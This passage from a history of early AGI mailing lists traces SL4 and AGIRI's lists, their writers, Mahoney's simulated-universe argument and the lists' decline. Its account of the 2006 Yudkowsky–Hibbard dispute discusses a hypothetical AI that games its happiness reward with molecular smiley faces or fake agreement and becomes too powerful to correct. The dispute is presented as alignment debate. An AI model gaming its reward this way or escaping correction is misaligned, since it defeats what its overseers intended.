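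No reply to message 230 has turned up, although one may be among the messages that no longer open. If anyone objected, Goertzel wasn't persuaded, since the paragraph about future AIs went into the paper with only one word changed, from "inference" to "synthesis".

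## Who wrote on the list, its overlap with SL4, and its decline

Ben Goertzel, Michael Wilson, Matt Mahoney and Stathis Papaioannou wrote all the Singularity list posts that can still be opened, apart from those in the thread about de Garis's predicted war. All but Papaioannou also wrote on SL4, the older list on superintelligent AI. This is a small sample, and the Singularity list surely had many more subscribers, some of whom may never have looked at SL4.

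### Writers in common

Goertzel was on SL4 by 2002, when he advertised there for programmers. In April 2004 Marc Geddes announced on SL4 that he was founding the Riemann Artificial Intelligence Institute and making "a big power play" in the race for AGI. Goertzel wished him luck in *I'm making my move! A new AGI Project is born*, but doubted that his own contacts would join anything so speculative.

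By September 2005 Goertzel and Wilson were arguing on SL4 about whether a thinking machine has to rely on behaviour that nobody can predict from its parts. *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?* (Wilson, 2005) set out Wilson's position in 12 numbered points. He wanted assurance only that an AI's goals would stay within certain bounds, and was happy for its other behaviour to be unpredictable. If that assurance proved impossible, he would probably settle for the best probabilistic methods available, though he thought it might make sense to enhance human intelligence first. He conceded much the same to Mahoney on the Singularity list a year later. He also told SL4 that he must stop spending so much time writing emails.

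Wilson wrote on the Singularity list as if his readers already knew the background. He referred to "Ben" and "Eliezer" by first name, used the abbreviation "FAI" for Friendly AI without explaining it, and introduced one opinion with "As I've mentioned previously". A newcomer who had never read SL4 would have found his posts hard to follow.

Richard Loosemore may have read the Singularity list, but no post of his there has turned up. He did write on SL4, and he explained at the top of his August 2005 essay on AI motives that most of it came from a reply to Goertzel there. In November 2007 he was on the AGI list, where J. Andrew Rogers told him that he misunderstood venture capital and that it was his own job to prove his project viable.

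The table dates some of the known posts by each writer. A dash means that none has turned up.

| Writer | SL4 | Singularity list | AGI list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Goertzel | 2002, 2004, 2005 | about October 2006 | November 2002 |
| Michael Wilson | 2005 | about October 2006 | – |
| Matt Mahoney | 2008, 2009 | about October 2006, March 2007 | – |
| Stathis Papaioannou | – | March 2007 | – |
| Richard Loosemore | 2005 | – | November 2007 |
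| Bill Hibbard | 2003, 2006 | – | 2003, 2006 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2003, 2005, 2006 | – | 2003, 2006 |

### Mahoney's simulated universe

Mahoney took at least one subject from the Singularity list to SL4. Around 1 March 2007 he argued on the Singularity list that the universe is probably a simulation. He started from a proof by the AI theorist Marcus Hutter that an agent seeking reward in an unknown environment does best by guessing, at each step, that the shortest program consistent with the agent's observations is running the environment. This is a version of Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations are better. The proof assumes that a computer could run the environment. Because Occam's razor works well in practice, Mahoney thought this assumption was probably true of our universe.

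He then ranked five kinds of simulation by the length of the program each would need, with the longest programs the least likely:

- A computer wired to a single brain, feeding it every nerve signal, would need about 10^13 bits.
- One that supplied only words and high-level descriptions would need about 10^9.
- A model of the Earth with people simulated from their DNA would need about 10^7.
- The laws of physics might take only hundreds of bits.
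- The shortest program of all would simply run every possible program, and we would be in one of those that support life.

Mahoney hoped this would reassure anyone who feared that the universe might suddenly be switched off. In the usual form of Hutter's theory, each extra bit halves a program's probability, so a 300-bit universe is about 2^10,000,000 times as likely as a ten-million-bit one.

The argument has a gap. Hutter proved that Occam's razor works if the environment is computable, which doesn't show that the environment must be computable if Occam's razor works. Even a computable universe need not be running on a computer.

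Papaioannou replied that the last kind of simulation hardly needs a computer. Under a suitable interpretation, a single physical state could count as carrying out every possible computation, just as a short string of letters contains every possible book if you can keep changing what the letters mean. This is useless for books, because you need the book before you can find it in the letters. But he thought that computations containing observers would not need anyone else to pick them out.

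Ten months later, Mahoney (2008) presented the idea on SL4 in *Evidence that the universe is simulated*, using arguments from physics. He pointed out that the universe has a finite age, size, mass and resolution, and calculated that its state would fit into about 2^404.6 bits, or roughly 10^122. A state this large is compatible with laws of a few hundred bits, since a short program can produce an enormous output.

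### The smiley-face dispute of June 2006

In June 2006 Yudkowsky and Hibbard had an argument elsewhere that would have suited the Singularity list well. In a draft book chapter on AI and existential risk, Yudkowsky had quoted a proposal that Hibbard published in 2001. Hibbard wanted to train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then build the result permanently into more intelligent machines, which would receive a reward when people were happy. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine, once superintelligent, would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

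Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would never make such a silly mistake. Yudkowsky thought the mistake was silly only by the programmers' standards. He told the story of a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs, but which learned to spot cloudy days instead. The network made no mistake by the criterion it was trained on, and a network the size of a galaxy would have learned the same thing from the same photographs. He argued that a young AI couldn't make molecular smiley faces, so its trainers could never mark them as wrong, and by the time it could make them, it would be too powerful to correct.

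Hibbard asked him whether learning from reward must lead to a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. It seemed contradictory to Hibbard that a machine could be clever enough to rule the world but unable to tell a person from a smiley face.

Yudkowsky answered, in a reply that Hibbard quoted in full on 15 June, that telling two things apart is different from sorting them the way somebody wants. Suppose the training examples are three human smiles, marked as good, and 12 pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, marked as bad. The rules "human smiles only" and "human smiles and smiley faces" both fit these examples perfectly. When the AI later meets a smiley face, it can distinguish it from a person, but nothing in the picture shows which rule its trainers meant.

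Hibbard thought that human agreement would teach an AI to recognize people and their happiness. He had given up on permanent, built-in recognition and now proposed two learning processes. One would keep relearning what people and their happiness look like, with people's agreement as its reward. The other would learn how to behave, with that happiness as its reward. Yudkowsky objected that recognizing agreement posed the same problem, because the AI might count tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement. Hibbard answered that people agree on what a human is, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn it too.

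Yudkowsky made the stronger argument in this exchange. Hibbard's machine would have to recognise real agreement before it could learn from it, and he didn't explain how it would start. But Hibbard was right that one story about a primitive network doesn't prove that every system that learns from reward will fail. He claimed only that his newer design was "more likely" to be friendly, and he thought that was about the best anyone could do.

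The messages went to SL4, two transhumanist lists and AGIRI's AGI list, but not to the Singularity list. Yudkowsky asked for an outside opinion on whether he was treating Hibbard fairly, so he presumably wanted a wide audience, and the omission might mean that the Singularity list hardly mattered yet. This is weak evidence, though, because the choice of lists may have been one person's habit. Hibbard's reply has the same addresses as Yudkowsky's message, as it would if he had simply replied to everybody.

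The archive numbers are also some evidence that the list was new or had only recently become active. Goertzel's post is number 230 and Wilson's is number 318, and both probably date from October 2006, which would mean 88 messages in a month or less. At that rate, the first 230 would have taken less than three months, so the archive would have started no earlier than that summer. Listbox numbered the AGI list 303 and the Singularity list 11983. If it assigned these numbers in order, the Singularity list was created much later than the AGI list. Goertzel's date of 2004 is still possible, because a quiet list could have existed for two years before it became busy or before the Mail Archive began copying it.

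### Sponsor, moderation and subject

Unlike the Singularity list's archived messages, SL4's contain no sponsor's name, though much of SL4's agenda came from Yudkowsky. Members didn't always agree with him. Wilson, for example, supported his work on keeping an AI's goals stable but told SL4 that he was "quite skeptical" of Yudkowsky's ideas about what those goals should be.

It is unclear how strictly anyone moderated the Singularity list in 2006. Wilson's accidental duplicate went out to everyone, so perhaps nobody checked messages first, or a moderator missed it. Nobody says in any message that quarrels over moderation on SL4 drove people to AGIRI's lists, though that is plausible. People did not simply move from one to the other. Hibbard used both SL4 and the AGI list from 2003, and Mahoney was writing on SL4 three years after his exchange with Wilson.

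Debate was already livelier on SL4 than on the AGI list in 2003. Hibbard's web page *SIAI critique* refers readers to SL4's archive, not the AGI list's, for the "lively discussion" that followed his attack on SIAI.

SL4 also covered the subjects that AGIRI divided between two lists. In October 2009, someone called Luke posted a to-do list on SL4 for building a friendly AI. His plan was to define friendliness, write automatic tests for it and for intelligence, and revise prototypes until one passed both. When the replies turned to mathematics, he complained that "it is no wonder you guys can't get anything done".

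Mahoney was one of those who had annoyed him. In *to-do list for strong, nice AI*, Mahoney (2009) took friendliness to mean doing what people want. He estimated that a full definition would take 10^17 bits, because it would have to describe 10 billion people who each know about 10 million bits that nobody else does. It would also have to specify who counts as a person, including embryos, people in comas and future mixtures of human and software. He added that nobody can mark an intelligence test without being cleverer than the one taking it. Luke disagreed, arguing that if you ask an AI to break a code, you can easily check the key it gives you. Mahoney asked what Luke would do if the AI said that the job would take 10^100 years. Luke was right about any key the AI produced, but he had no way to check a claim that finding one would take too long. The thread could have been posted to either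 of AGIRI's lists.

### Later moderators and the missing sign-up page

The latest dated message on the Singularity list that can still be opened is Papaioannou's, from March 2007, but the list continued after that. In his undated note, Goertzel wrote that both lists were "still rolling along". John Rose helped him run the AGI list. Giulio Prisco, a transhumanist writer, and Amara Angelica of KurzweilAI.net, a website about future technology founded by Ray Kurzweil, helped him run the Singularity list.

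Goertzel's note probably dates from about 2010 or later. When he wrote it, he had just replaced a sign-up page that had been offline for years. If that was the page about the lists on AGIRI's website, it was still in use in November 2007, when the footers linked to it.

No yearly message count, final message or Topicbox address has been found for the Singularity list, so its decline is partly inferred from missing evidence. The AGI list left a much longer record. Rogers's message of November 2007 is number 8737 in its archive, or about 140 messages a month if the archive began in autumn 2002. In February 2017 the AGI list was still on Listbox, where Jim Bromer and Logan Streondj spent a week arguing about whether a computer program with feedback loops could be conscious.

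By October 2024 the AGI list had moved to Topicbox. That month's exchange is less impressive than it looks, because it started on a computational neuroscience list. Grossberg had complained there that the Nobel committee had honoured John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for models that others had discovered first, and someone replied with a copy to the AGI list. But people on the AGI list did take up the argument, and one asked Grossberg how his own model avoids overfitting, or memorising examples without learning anything general from them.

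### Why the Singularity list faded

Goertzel said the growth of social networks had made email lists less important, though he thought lists were still useful and email would probably outlive many of the networks. The missing sign-up page probably contributed to the decline too. Every message included instructions for leaving through Listbox, but there was no longer an obvious way to join. A list that lost 15% of its members a year and gained none would shrink to about half its size in four years.

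The AGI list had the same sponsor, missing page and competition from social networks, but it survived, so something else must have hurt the Singularity list more. The most likely cause is that people had many other places to discuss its subject.

LessWrong, a community blog about rationality, was the most important of these. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, Dai (2010) explained why he liked it to a mailing list he had started about the idea that all possible universes exist. He was by then spending most of his online discussion time on LessWrong. Readers there could vote on posts and comments, and email lists of the time had nothing like this. Members also kept to fairly strict standards of clarity and logic, and the threaded layout made arguments much easier to follow. Dai warned that LessWrong expected newcomers to read a good deal before they disagreed with anyone. One subscriber,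 John Mikes, looked at the site and found the discussion mediocre, especially given how many points it had received.

SL4 lost out badly to LessWrong. In or after 2010, someone proposed formally closing SL4, then reported on LessWrong that the site was about a thousand times more active than the list. The proposal got a mixed and muted response. Some LessWrong readers cared more about saving the old messages, and one offered to import them into Google Groups. LessWrong plausibly drew people from the Singularity list too, since that list shared writers and subjects with SL4, but nobody is on record as leaving AGIRI's list for LessWrong.

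People still discussed the Singularity by email. In April 2010, three weeks after Dai's post, a newcomer called Skeletori brought an argument against the Singularity to Dai's old list, hoping that knowledgeable people there would comment. Skeletori thought that a self-improving AI would have to search for improvements largely by guesswork, and would get stuck for long periods. Jason Resch replied that people who copied their minds into computers might think a million times faster, living through 2,700 years in a day, and would seem to everyone else to have run away. Skeletori agreed, having assumed that "runaway" meant something more miraculous.

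Loosemore was still posting in February 2011 on one of the transhumanist lists that had carried the smiley-face dispute. He wrote there that he was working on strong AI in between teaching, fundraising and "writing to the listosphere". People could still argue about the Singularity on several email lists, and AGIRI's gave them little they couldn't find elsewhere.
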